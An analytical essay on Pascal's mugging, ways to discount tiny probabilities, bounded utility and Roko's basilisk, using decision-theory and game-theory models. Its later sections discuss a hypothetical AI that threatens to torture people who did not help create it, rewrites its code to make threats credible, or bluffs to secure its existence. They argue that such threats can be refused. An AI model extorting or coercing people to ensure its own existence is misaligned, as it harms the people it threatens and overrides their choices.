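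*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the EA Forum, responds that people should judge policies rather than single occasions. If each drive has a one in a million chance of a serious crash, the risk on any single drive is too small to justify fastening a seatbelt. But over a lifetime of 50,000 drives, the chance of a crash is about 1 in 20, so the sensible question is whether to make a habit of wearing one.

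Judging policies doesn't help when a risk is split among different outcomes of a single act. Barrington describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles and ignore chances below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray. If Boris's does, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so he must not fire. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people inside and the other with 101. Each building has only a 0.002 chance of being hit, so she ignores both outcomes and fires.

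In the same way, someone who ignores small probabilities can end up ignoring everything. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some large number. If there are 100,000 equally likely results, the average prize is about $50,000 and the most a player can lose is $1. Anybody should play, but each result has a 1 in 100,000 chance, so someone using Buffon's threshold would ignore all of them.

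*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping neighbouring outcomes before discounting, which would treat Doris's two buildings as one outcome again. Kosonen discusses a more systematic method, Tail Discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes. In Doris's case, the 101 deaths fall in the ignored tail, but the chance of at least 99 deaths is 0.004, so the smaller building still counts and she must not fire. Pruss's game is still worth playing after a few results at each end are ignored. Pascal still keeps his wallet, because the mugger's reward falls in the ignored upper tail.

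A different problem with Tail Discounting is that a clever trader can exploit people who use it. Suppose you hold a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a second draw, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an enormous prize. Your overall chance of winning the prize is one in a million, so with Buffon's threshold you ignore it and swap the ticket for one that pays $1 if you reach the second draw. If you reach it, the prize you gave up has a 1 in 1,000 chance and now counts, so you pay to get back a ticket you could have kept for free. You could avoid this by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, but Kosonen argues that this leads to untenable results when combined with discounting.

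Kosonen (2025) explains in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that fanatics have a similar problem. Suppose a fanatic owns a St. Petersburg game in which every prize is slightly larger than usual. Her prize will be finite, and she values an ordinary St. Petersburg game above any finite prize, so once she knows the result she will pay $100 to exchange her prize for an ordinary game. Foreseeing this, she pays $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, and so pays to keep a game she already owned. The fact that discounters can be exploited is therefore a poor reason to prefer fanaticism to discounting.

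### Small risks in large groups

Suppose a million people each do something that has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing the same disaster. If they all use Buffon's threshold, they all ignore the risk, yet the chance that at least one of them causes the disaster is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Kosonen gives an example with one act and many possible victims. Somebody fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, which excites everybody for a few seconds. Each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so under discounting each person is better off if the gun is fired, even though the bullet will probably hit someone.

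Her remedy, which she calls Collective Difference-Making, is for people to consider whether the group has more than a negligible chance of making a difference. The million people would then consider the 63% and stop. But this makes a person's duty depend on what strangers can do. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and a defence station with a tiny chance of deflecting it. Under her remedy, the station's operator should try if there are enough other stations but not if it is the only one, even though its own chance of success is the same in both cases.

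The remedy still allows people to ignore the mugger. Small chances add up across a group only if they are sufficiently independent. If a million people all face the same mugger, their chances all depend on whether he has magical powers, so he is no more likely to reward anybody when they all pay than when one does.

### Refusing without a threshold

Bounded utility limits how much an outcome can be worth, without changing its probability. Suppose that no life, however long and happy, could be worth more to Pascal than a million Utils, where one Util is a happy day. The mugger can then offer at most a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of a million Utils, which has an expected value of one ten-billionth of a Util. The wallet is worth one Util, so Pascal keeps it, and a larger promise makes no difference. Yudkowsky's version involves a threat, so it requires a limit on how bad an outcome can be.

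The limit has to be fairly low, though. If it were 100 quadrillion Utils, the same offer could be worth up to 10 Utils, and Pascal would pay.

The orthodox view in decision theory is that utilities are bounded, because the standard axioms of expected utility imply it. In ethics, this view has some unappealing results besides the dependence on distant galaxies that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Kosonen (2022) imagines a choice between two options whose results depend on a coin toss. On heads, the first option creates a great many unhappy lives and the second creates far more. On tails, the first gives one person a lollipop and the second gives two people lollipops. If the first option's misery is already close to the lower limit, the additional unhappy lives barely count, and the second lollipop can make the second option better. A limit is easier to accept for somebody thinking only about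 their own life, although Beckstead and Thomas's doubts about a limit on misery still apply.

*Expected Value Fanaticism* discusses two other ways to refuse. The first is to leave whatever you know to be false out of the calculation. If you know that the stranger has no magical powers, you can ignore his promises without setting a numerical threshold. The second, from Tarsney, is to require only that people never choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Paying the mugger gives Pascal a better chance of astronomical happiness but a worse chance of still having his wallet tomorrow, so neither option dominates and he may refuse. Uncertainty about everything else that affects how well things go can sometimes make the fanatical option dominate, and so require choosing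 it, but this happens less readily when the probabilities are tiny.

In response to Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that the prior probability that you can affect *N* people should be inversely proportional to *N*. He reasoned that for each person who can decide the fate of *N* others, there are *N* people who can't, so if *N* is large, you are very unlikely to be the one who can. This is often called the leverage penalty.

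Suppose you give a one in a billion chance to a stranger's claim that he will kill one person by magic unless you pay him $5. If he threatens *N* people instead, the chance falls to one in a billion divided by *N*. The expected number of deaths is then one billionth, whatever number he names. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, averting his threat is worth one cent, which is too little to justify paying him $5.

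Yudkowsky objected that a person who reasons this way would have to keep disbelieving the mugger despite overwhelming evidence. If the mugger threatens 10^100 people, the penalty reduces the probability that his threat is real to at most 1 in 10^100. If he then performs a feat that is 10^24 times more likely if his powers are real than if they are not, the probability is still no more than about 1 in 10^76, so you would still have to conclude that he is a fraud.

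The penalty also does nothing against Bostrom's mugger, who promises all those happy days to Pascal himself. Only one person is affected, so dividing by the number of people affected changes nothing.

### When belief moves the probability

The basilisk's probability can rise as more people believe in it, so a person who ignores it today may have to take it into account later. The table below continues the invented example in which the AI, if it exists, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of punishing people who didn't help.

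| Chance that the AI is built | Chance of punishment | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (hardly anyone believes) | 1 in a trillion | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| 1 in 1,000 (belief has spread) | 1 in a million | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| 1 in 2 (belief is widespread) | 1 in 2,000 | Count | Count | Count |

Monton's threshold gives no protection here, even when hardly anybody believes the threat. Buffon's and Condorcet's do, but only until belief becomes widespread. If everybody adopted Buffon's threshold at the beginning, nobody would help out of fear, so the chance would stay low and everybody would remain right to ignore it. If people choose their own thresholds, as Monton allows, those with the lowest might help first. Their help could raise the chance above the next person's threshold, and so on, without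 anybody changing their mind about what counts as negligible.

A threshold also means that a tiny change in probability can have a huge effect on a decision. If the penalty is as bad as losing a billion days, a person with Buffon's threshold ignores the basilisk when its probability is 1 in 10,001. At 1 in 9,999, the same person counts an expected loss of about 100,000 days, or more than 270 years. A slightly worse news report could therefore take them from ignoring the threat to having a reason to give up their whole life because of it.

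Bounded utility makes this much less abrupt. If the worst possible penalty is as bad as losing a million days, the expected loss is less than a tenth of a second in the table's first row, one day in the second and 500 days in the third. Someone asked for a day's work would refuse in the first case, be indifferent in the second and agree in the third. The decision still depends on what other people believe, but describing an even worse penalty cannot change it. Setting aside what you know to be false has a similar weakness, because a person who knows today that nobody will build the basilisk might not know it after a million people have started trying.

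Hanson's penalty does very little against a threat to one person, because each potential helper is deciding about their own punishment, not the fate of 10^100 strangers. Someone could extend the penalty by counting days instead of people, since you would be unlikely to find yourself in the short period that decides the rest of a very long existence. But if an ordinary life lasts 30,000 days and the punishment lasts a thousand years, counting days reduces the probability only by a factor of about 13.

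The group objection may be a stronger argument against helping to build the basilisk than against ignoring its threat. When a million people ignore the small chance that the basilisk will punish them, their risks don't add up as they do for the million people who cause a disaster, because they all face the same AI, and it either punishes or it doesn't. The risks that helpers take may well add up. Suppose that a million frightened people each give the project a day's work, and that each day's work has an independent one in a million chance of supplying what the builders need. Each helper's contribution almost certainly makes no difference, but there is still about a 63% chance that the helpers together make it possible to build the AI they fear.

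## The case that opposite threats cancel out

Someone who takes every small chance into account may still have a reason to ignore the basilisk. For any threat against people who don't help, it is easy to imagine an opposite threat against people who do. If the two are equally likely and equally bad, they cancel out, leaving only what the person would give up by helping.

### Gods who punish believers

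Philosophers first used this reply against Pascal's wager, and they call it the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well the same way. Christianity and Islam can each promise an infinite reward, so the argument recommends two religions that nobody can follow at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* notes that J. L. Mackie later added the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. It also notes James Cargile's point that there are infinitely many possible gods, since for each real number *x* there could be a god who prefers contemplating *x* to any other activity.

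Adding more religions to Pascal's Wager does little to support unbelief, because a person who picks any of them at least has a chance of the reward. The case for unbelief depends on a possible god who prefers unbelievers. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, considers a "skeptic-favoring god" who saves people without religious beliefs and annihilates the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a harsher one, Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him.

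If the rewards are infinite, unbelief has an infinite expected value as long as there is some chance, however small, of a god who rewards it. Belief and unbelief then have the same expected value.

Duncan thinks this is too easy. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, only one of them white. One lottery ticket wins if you draw a black marble, and another wins if you draw the white one. Anybody would choose the first ticket, and would still choose it if the prize were infinite, even though both tickets would then have the same infinite expected value. So Duncan replaces the infinite reward with a finite one, *H*, which can be as large as the argument needs. Belief is then better than unbelief only if

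*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *k*/*H*,

where *p*₁ is the chance of a god who saves only Christians, *p*₂ is the chance of a god who saves only sceptics, and *k* is roughly what the believer gives up in this life. Because *H* is enormous, the right-hand side is practically zero, and the likelier god wins. A chance of 0.002% against 0.001% would settle the matter.

### A mugger who punishes people for paying

The mugger might also do the opposite of what he says. In Bostrom's story, his final offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of 100 Utils for Pascal. But he might instead be a malicious Operator of the Seventh Dimension who inflicts 1,000 quadrillion days of misery on anyone who hands over a wallet. If that is exactly as likely as his keeping his promise, and a miserable day is as bad as a happy day is good, the two possibilities cancel out and Pascal keeps his wallet.

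Suppose instead that Pascal finds the malicious Operator 90% as likely as the generous one. The expected gain from paying is then 100 − 90 = 10 Utils, and since the wallet is worth only 1 Util, he should pay. He should refuse only if the malicious Operator is more than 99% as likely. If both stakes are a thousand times larger, that threshold rises to 99.999%. So as long as Pascal finds the malicious Operator even slightly less likely, the mugger can make paying the better choice by naming a bigger number.

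Commenters on Yudkowsky's original post disagreed about whether the opposite possibilities could balance exactly. One pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause a near-infinite amount of suffering outside our simulation, but nobody avoids typing it, because there is no reason to think it would do harm rather than good. Another answered that the mugger has at least said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third replied that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so either the habits of ordinary people are a poor guide to his or he has already told an outrageous lie.

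The third commenter is right that the mugger's word is weak evidence. But the two possibilities cancel exactly only if it is no evidence, or if something else fully offsets it. Yudkowsky accepted the many-gods reply to the original wager, but for this reason he rejected it for finite stakes. An AI that actually calculated the probabilities would act on any remaining difference, however tiny.

### Rival AIs

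The reply to the basilisk is weaker when it relies on an AI that punishes people for having helped to build it. Such an AI would be like Martin's perverse master, and it is hard to see what it would gain. One worried LessWrong user argued on these grounds that the many-gods objection doesn't carry over, because a god who punishes belief is as easy to imagine as a god who rewards it, while an AI with almost any goal would rather exist than not.

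However, the opposite threat can come from a second AI that also wants to exist. Suppose that whichever AI comes first can prevent all the others. Helping to create AI A then makes AI B less likely to exist. So if wanting to exist gives A a reason to punish people who didn't help it, it gives B an equally strong reason to punish the people who did.

A rival AI might also offer better terms than the basilisk. A LessWrong commenter proposed "Roko's Judge", an AI that makes the same threat against people who don't support it but also promises its supporters a wonderful reward. If the two AIs are equally likely, a selfish person should choose the Judge, since only the Judge offers a reward. The commenter then imagined an AI that offers the same terms for a single payment of $1,000, or even one cent, and finally an AI that offers only rewards and punishes nobody. The commenter argued that people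 would prefer this last AI, so it would attract the most support and win.

I doubt that the cheapest offer would win.

A million people who pay one cent each contribute $10,000, while one frightened millionaire who gives up everything contributes a hundred times as much. The AIs also don't exist yet, so the only bidding is between people who make up stories about them. Even if the Judge outbids the basilisk, anyone who accepts the Judge's offer still gives up their money because of a threat from an imaginary AI.

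The philosopher Alan Hájek raised the same worry about religions, whose followers could keep claiming better heavens. Duncan answers that *H* only represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good, so no sect gains by naming a larger number. That answer doesn't work for the basilisk if its penalty is a definite number of days, because a rival can always threaten more.

### How close the balance has to be

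Let *a* be the chance that the first AI exists and punishes people who didn't help, and *b* the chance that a rival exists and punishes people who did. If both penalties have size *P* and helping costs *c*, helping is worthwhile when

(*a* − *b*) × *P* > *c*.

Suppose that helping takes one day and that either penalty is as bad as losing a trillion days. Let *a* be 0.001 and *b* be 0.000999999. Most people would call these chances equal, since they differ by only one in a billion. But a billionth of a trillion days is 1,000 days, so helping saves 999 days on average, after subtracting the day it takes. Helping would be pointless only if *a* exceeded *b* by no more than one in a trillion.

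The penalties have to match as well. If the rival's penalty is worse by one part in 100,000, the result reverses. Helping the first AI then loses about 9,000 days, which gives the person a strong reason to work against it. So somebody who maximises expected value can carry on with ordinary life only if the two threats are almost exactly equal, and otherwise will do what one of the AIs demands.

Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, extends the problem to grocery shopping. The mugger tells a modern descendant of Pascal that the road to one shop passes an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop is no safer, because its bright orange branding might put some future leader who shops there in a rash mood. He proposes treating the two risks as equal and choosing the shop he likes. The mugger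 says this is a mistake, because the two stories needn't be equally plausible, and even the smallest difference in plausibility is enough to decide between the shops.

### Whether fame tips the balance

Defenders of the basilisk can argue that its fame breaks the symmetry, a reply that no mugger could use. People can only set out to build an AI they have thought of. Many have heard of Roko's basilisk, while hardly anybody has heard of any particular rival, so the basilisk has more potential helpers. An unknown rival also has little reason to threaten people who can't foresee it. In the example above, an advantage of slightly more than one in a trillion would be enough.

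Some defenders of Pascal made a similar argument about tradition. Jordan suggested dismissing outlandish gods that have "no backing of tradition", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Saka replied that Pascal's contemporaries knew about Judaism, Islam, Greco-Roman paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have thought of more. But tradition can only be evidence about which god exists, because worship doesn't create gods, whereas the basilisk's fame could help cause the thing people fear.

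Bartha models a person who keeps repeating Pascal's wager. Rival gods compete for her allegiance, rather like populations competing to survive. In each round, her probabilities shift towards the gods that looked like better bets in the previous round, until the probabilities stop changing. These shifts change only her beliefs, but if people moved their money and labour between rival AIs in the same way, each AI's actual chance of being built would shift too, and a small early lead could grow.

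Still, the basilisk's fame doesn't mean that anyone will build it. Millions of people can describe a vampire, but nobody is trying to make one. People who hear about the basilisk may laugh or forget it, and those who design AI systems may choose the systems' goals for reasons unrelated to the story. An AI that nobody had heard of or predicted could also punish the basilisk's helpers, perhaps because it regards helping an extortionist as a crime.

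The basilisk's fame may also create opponents, like Roko himself. Suppose that each frightened helper raises the basilisk's chance by one in a trillion and each opponent lowers it by the same amount. If the story produces 10,000 helpers and 11,000 opponents, the chance falls by one in a billion, which is as large as the difference in the earlier example but in the opposite direction. Whether fame makes the basilisk more likely therefore depends on what people do after hearing of it, and counting the people who know the name doesn't show what they will do.

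It is also unclear exactly what is famous. Duncan notes that Christian scripture is no evidence for a morally flawed god who favours Christians, because that isn't the god it describes. Similarly, Roko's AI was benevolent and Horosphere's is selfish, so the fame of the first may not support the second. Fame can favour the general idea of an AI that punishes people who didn't help, but the rival AI fits that idea too. Anybody who thinks about the basilisk for a few minutes is likely to think of a competitor.

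### Not knowing which way the balance tips

Not knowing which threat is likelier is different from knowing that the two are equally likely. If the threats balance exactly, a selfish person who helps is making a mistake, because they give up a day and gain nothing. But a person who has no idea which threat is likelier can't calculate whether to help.

Having no idea which of two options is better is different from knowing that they are equal. If they are exactly equal, an extra dollar for choosing one of them should decide the matter. But an extra dollar doesn't help somebody who has no idea which of two careers would make their life go better. Choosing between the basilisk and its rival seems much more like choosing a career.

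If a person doesn't know which of two opposite threats is more likely, the threats cancel out only if the person gives each direction a probability of almost exactly one half. Suppose that the chances differ by one in a billion, and that the person is 51% confident that the difference favours the basilisk. With a stake of a trillion days, the expected benefit of helping is 51% of 1,000 days minus 49% of 1,000 days, which is 20 days for one day's work. Any confidence above 50.05% would be enough to justify helping.

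There is also little reason to start from a probability of one half. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, you either win a lottery or you don't, but that doesn't give you an even chance of winning. The encyclopedia suggests that a person with no evidence might rationally assign no probability at all.

People can sometimes choose without probabilities. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a magician tosses a coin that might be biased to any degree. You win $1 for a correct guess, plus $1 for betting on heads, whatever the result. Betting on heads pays at least $1 and betting on tails pays at most $1, so you should bet on heads even if you don't know the coin's bias. The same reasoning doesn't settle whether to help the basilisk, because helping is better if only the basilisk exists, and not helping is better if only the rival exists or if neither does.

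A person could instead use a range of probabilities. If *a* − *b* might be anywhere from minus one in a billion to plus one in a billion, the value of helping could range from a loss of 1,001 days to a gain of 999. Expected value then neither requires nor forbids helping. The person may decide on other grounds, such as wanting to spend the day on something else, or not wanting to help build something that tortures people.

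Duncan reaches a similar conclusion about Pascal's wager. He thinks scripture makes the Christian god slightly more likely, but that a perfectly good god would be a little less likely to punish people for respecting a lack of evidence. The Christian god and the opposite god are both extremely improbable, and nobody can weigh these considerations precisely enough to tell which is more likely. So the sceptic can reasonably refuse the wager, and the believer can't use it to justify believing.

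This defence works only if a person is unsure which threat is more likely, not just how likely each one is. If *a* is 1 in 1,000 and *b* is certainly less than half of that, helping gains at least 500 million days, whatever the exact value of *b*.

It seems reasonable to be unsure whether the basilisk or an opposite threat is likelier. The main reason to expect an AI to punish people who didn't help it is that it wants to exist, and a rival AI would have the same reason to punish people who helped the first one. The basilisk's fame might make either threat likelier. One LessWrong user also argued that AIs with roughly human values may be the largest single group among possible future AIs, because failed attempts to give an AI such values would produce AIs with many different values. An AI with roughly human values might well disapprove of people who helped a torturer. These arguments don't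 show that the threats are equally likely, and better evidence could one day show which is likelier. Until then, a person can ignore the basilisk without miscalculating, but can't claim to have proved that someone who worries about it has miscalculated.

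## The case for refusing to yield to threats

How much anyone should fear the basilisk, or a rival AI, depends on how likely it is to punish people once it exists. Commenters on Roko's post doubted that his AI would have a reason to punish anyone. Yudkowsky added that a threat of this kind is only worth making if people give in to it, so people should have a policy of not giving in.

### Why the threat may be empty

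In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) describes blackmail as a game in which the victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts that choice or punishes the victim. Ellsberg points out that threats are by nature rather implausible, because carrying one out usually leaves the threatener worse off. For example, a blackmailer who publishes compromising photographs can no longer demand money for keeping them private.

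The same game can describe the basilisk, using invented numbers. A person who helps loses one day, and the punishment is as bad as losing a million days. The AI gains 99 units from each person who helps and loses 1 unit for each person it punishes.

| The person | The AI | Person's result (days) | AI's result (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Does nothing | −1 | 99 |
| Refuses | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
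| Refuses | Punishes | −1,000,000 | −1 |

Solving a game like this starts with the last move. Once the person has refused, the AI gets 0 by doing nothing and −1 by punishing, so it does nothing. The person can work this out beforehand. Yielding would lose them a day and refusing would lose them nothing, so they refuse. Raising the penalty to a trillion days would change nothing, because the AI still wouldn't inflict it.

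An AI that follows causal decision theory would reason this way, since nothing it does can cause people to have helped it in the past. In a 2014 Reddit comment reproduced on LessWrong, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk.

The AI might still have a causal reason to punish if it wants to influence other people. A gang smashes the windows of a shop that didn't pay in order to make other shops pay. But if an AI wanted to frighten people into obeying it in 2040, punishing those who disobeyed it in 2040 would be more direct than torturing people for how they spent their money in 2026.

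The reasoning also assumes that the AI would prefer not to punish people if it gained nothing by it. If its builders made punishment one of its goals, it would punish people for its own sake, and working backwards through the game would no longer show that they are safe.

### When a threat is worth making

Now suppose that the AI could commit itself before people choose. It will punish everyone who refuses, and people know that nothing will change its mind. A share *r* of them would give in, and each of these is worth *g* to the AI. Punishing each of the others costs it *k*. On average, the threat then brings the AI *r* × *g* − (1 − *r*) × *k* per person, which is more than zero only if

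*r* > *k*/(*g* + *k*).

If *k* and *g* are both 1, more than half of the people have to give in. Out of 100 people, 50 who help bring in 50 units, and punishing the other 50 uses them all up. If *g* is 99, the AI breaks even when only one person in 100 gives in, because that person's help pays for punishing the other 99. (*g* should include only help that the threat brings in, since somebody who would have helped anyway adds nothing.)

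If nobody would give in, the threat loses money whatever *g* is. So the AI's reason to threaten people comes from how they would respond. The penalty does not appear in the formula, so a harsher penalty helps the AI only if it makes more people give in.

However, the share of people who have to give in could be extremely small. Punishing one person might take almost none of a superintelligence's resources, while existing a little earlier might be worth a great deal to it. If *g* is a million times *k*, about one person in a million is enough. Horosphere suggests that the AI could use even fewer resources by punishing people only in a small, random selection of possible worlds. If *g* and *k* are both 1 and the AI punishes only one refuser in 100, the average resources used per refuser fall to 0.01, and the share who have to give in drops from a half to about 1%. But every refuser's risk also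 falls by a factor of 100, so the penalty has to be 100 times worse to be equally frightening, just as Pascal's mugger offsets a low probability with a larger stake.

An AI that carries out its threat to torture people could also lose more than it seems to. Horosphere discusses the possibility that a superintelligence friendly to evolved life might one day meet the torturing AI and attack it. If the AI expected to lose even a millionth of the space within its reach, its threats would have to gain it at least that much to be worthwhile. Horosphere doubts that this would deter the AI, because the two might be too far apart ever to meet, and unfriendly AIs might greatly outnumber friendly ones.

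It is also unclear how an AI that doesn't exist yet could commit itself to anything. An AI that follows causal decision theory might rewrite its own code to make its threats credible. But the LessWrong user Tailcalled, whom Horosphere quotes, points out that this would only give it a reason to carry out threats made after the rewrite. It would have no reason to punish people for choices they had already made.

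Horosphere answers with Newcomb's problem. A very good predictor puts a million pounds in a closed box only if it has predicted that you will take that box alone and leave a second box. Your choice can't cause the money to be there, yet people who take only the closed box usually get the million. Horosphere thinks an AI that follows a logical decision theory might similarly punish people because being the kind of AI that punishes makes it more likely to exist. This is the only version of the threat that causal reasoning doesn't refute, and Yudkowsky directed most of his reply at it.

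### Accepting trades and ignoring threats

In his 2010 comment on Roko's post, Yudkowsky wrote that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". This is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. If everybody ignores blackmail, an AI gains nothing by attempting it, and if no AI attempts it, a person gains nothing by becoming someone who would give in. In LessWrong's story of Alice and Bob, a well-designed Alice would commit to resisting Bob's blackmail but would still make ordinary contracts with him.

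But it isn't the only equilibrium, as Yudkowsky's own model of blackmail shows. *The Blackmail Equation*, a 2010 LessWrong post, explains the model with a baron who is having an affair with a countess. If the affair comes out, each of them loses 100. If she pays him to keep quiet, she loses 10 and he gains 10. The baron chooses among four tactics, and the countess responds to each in whatever way is best for her.

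| The baron's tactic | Her best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Never reveal | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron chooses blackmail, the countess pays, and neither can do better by changing only their own choice. He never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. According to the post, he could just as well threaten to burn down his palace and boil himself in tar too.

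All this depends on the countess treating the baron's tactic as a fact she can't influence. If her refusal is the fixed fact instead, the baron loses 100 by blackmailing her and nothing by keeping quiet, so he keeps quiet. They can't both be right in treating their own policy as fixed and the other's as adjustable. One commenter concluded that whoever commits first wins. Another replied that "first" means nothing here, because a program's code determines how it will respond to a threat before anybody makes one.

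The countess at least faces a real baron, whereas a person who worries about the basilisk has not received a threat from anyone. They have imagined an AI that has already committed itself to the threat, and they could equally well imagine one that has noticed they won't give in.

Yudkowsky's policy also requires a way to tell trades from threats. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, another LessWrong post, questions whether blackmail is a basic concept in decision theory or just a label for situations people find offensive. People usually compare a proposal with a default in which the proposer does nothing special, but the default isn't always clear.

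One possible test for telling a threat from a trade is to ask how the other side would treat you if nothing could influence your behaviour. Roko's AI would presumably leave you alone, since torturing you would be pointless, so the torture is a threat. But suppose an AI was going to kill everybody anyway, to use the land for something else, and offers to spare those who helped it. By this test, its offer is a trade. An extortionist could exploit the test by becoming an agent that hurts people by default. Refusing all threats is a good policy against Roko's basilisk, but it doesn't settle how to respond to every AI that wants help.

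### Bluffing is cheaper than punishing

Even an AI that could commit to punishing people would do better to bluff. Its aim is to get their help, and they help because they expect to be punished if they don't. The best outcome for the AI is that everybody believes the threat and it never uses resources to carry it out. Yudkowsky compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where you do best if the other player trusts you to cooperate and you then defect.

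Suppose again that *g* is 99 and *k* is 1, and that ten people in 100 would give in whether or not the AI was serious. A serious AI gets 990 units from them and spends 90 on punishing the rest, which leaves 900. A bluffing AI keeps all 990. Being serious is worthwhile only if it makes more people give in. If an eleventh person would give in to a serious AI but not to a bluffing one, the serious AI gets 1,089 and spends 89, which leaves 1,000, more than the bluffer's 990.

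More generally, let *r*₁ be the share of people who give in if the AI really would punish, and *r*₀ the share who give in if it is bluffing. Punishing pays only if

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *g* > (1 − *r*₁) × *k*.

If people can't tell a serious AI from a bluffing one, the two shares are equal and the left-hand side is zero. Punishing is then never worthwhile, no matter how many people the threat has frightened.

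A reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why an AI wouldn't torture people if this made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. The inequality shows that a slight increase might well be enough, and in the example it takes less than one extra person in 100. But the extra help has to come from people who would have noticed a bluff. Torturing someone in 2045 frightens people in 2026 only if they can tell that it will happen.

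Under Yudkowsky's decision theory, two agents need strong knowledge of each other to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even when both badly want to. He wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to get themselves blackmailed by a future AI, even if they were trying to. He saw no reason why anybody would try, since succeeding would only give the AI a motive to hurt them. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post by a LessWrong moderator, adds that vaguely imagining a future AI is nothing like simulating one accurately enough to make a deal with it, for which the moderator would want at least a planet-sized brain.

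Horosphere objects that a person only needs to understand the part of a superintelligence's mind that decides whether to torture people, and that the argument for the basilisk is simple enough for humans to follow. But a person can follow an argument without knowing whether somebody will act on it. A poker player may understand why an opponent with a strong hand would bet heavily, and still not know whether this opponent is bluffing. Horosphere grants that if an AI that follows a logical decision theory can discard the argument for torture, then anyone who found the argument convincing was mistaken, but a human has no way to check whether the AI can discard it.

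Yudkowsky also said that he knew of other obstacles, which he would not describe in case someone found a way around them. Readers can't assess obstacles he hasn't described, so these shouldn't count for much. He later explained that Roko's original scenario had seemed obviously wrong to him, but that the whole class of similar scenarios had seemed potentially dangerous.

### Norms among distant agents

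Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about when agents can trade without contact, thinks that people who worry about a single blackmailer misunderstand how such trade would work. In the usual account, two civilisations reach a deal by simulating each other. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that this takes more computation than necessary, because each side can instead write a short argument or proof about what the other would accept. An agent that can do this with one distant civilisation can do it with a great many, so it should care more about what they would all accept than about what any one of them demands. They could settle on shared norms and refuse certain kinds of trade altogether, much as countries impose embargoes.

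Critch expects many of these norms to concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent before you cross it. One norm he suggests is that if you let somebody affect your beliefs, they should give you beliefs that are true and helpful. An AI that frightened people into working for it would probably be breaking that norm.

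If other agents enforced such norms, more people would have to give in for an extorting AI to break even. In the example where *g* is 99 and *k* is 1, one person in 100 has to give in. If the AI also lost 98 units of trade for each person it punished, *k* would rise to 99, and half of the people would have to give in.

But Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey these norms. A commenter on Critch's post thought that most of the agents in question might be AIs that other civilisations built by accident, with goals nobody intended. One reviewer added that very powerful agents have less reason to be nice. The reviewer also thought that humans may not be advanced enough to count as members of the club, and that their treatment of animals might already have disqualified them. Horosphere similarly worries that, since people don't bargain with pigs, a superintelligence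 that sees little difference between pigs and people may not bargain with people.

Critch returned to the idea in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), which examines the moral verdicts that very different intelligent beings would reach if each were trying to give the same answer as the rest. They seem unlikely to approve of torturing people for not donating. However, an AI can still do something it knows most intelligent beings would condemn.

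Critch's argument is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's. If distant agents can reach agreements through short arguments, a human may not need a planet-sized brain to become a target. Horosphere makes this point, and one anxious reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* found Critch's post frightening for a similar reason. But being extorted requires more knowledge than refusing does. A person can refuse to comply without knowing anything about the AI, but the AI gains by punishing only if that person's choice depends on whether it really would punish.

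### People who give in and people who can't commit

Some people might give in regardless of what Yudkowsky advises. Horosphere points out that many people remain deeply disturbed by the basilisk even after reading the arguments against it, and that some of them seem likely to act on it. If two people in 100 give in and *g* is 99, the AI gains 198 units and uses only 98 to punish the rest, so the 98 people who refused suffer because two gave in.

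This assumes that the AI treats everybody alike. But an AI that searches for the individuals who defied it, as Horosphere's does, should easily tell the two from the 98. It gains nothing by threatening someone it can see will refuse, so *r* is zero for that person, whatever other people do.

A defender of the basilisk could reply that frightened people can only foresee a crude rule, such as "it punishes everyone who refuses", and that the AI has to follow that rule for the threat to work on them. But this reply assumes that they can predict the AI well enough to know that it isn't bluffing but not well enough to know whether it makes exceptions, which is a peculiar combination.

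Horosphere also worries about people who heard too late that they should have committed to refusing, and who doubt that a commitment made now would work. An AI can bind itself by altering its own code, but humans are bad at binding themselves and can break a vow soon after making it. However, a person can refuse the basilisk without a vow, just by not helping it, even if they think about it every day.

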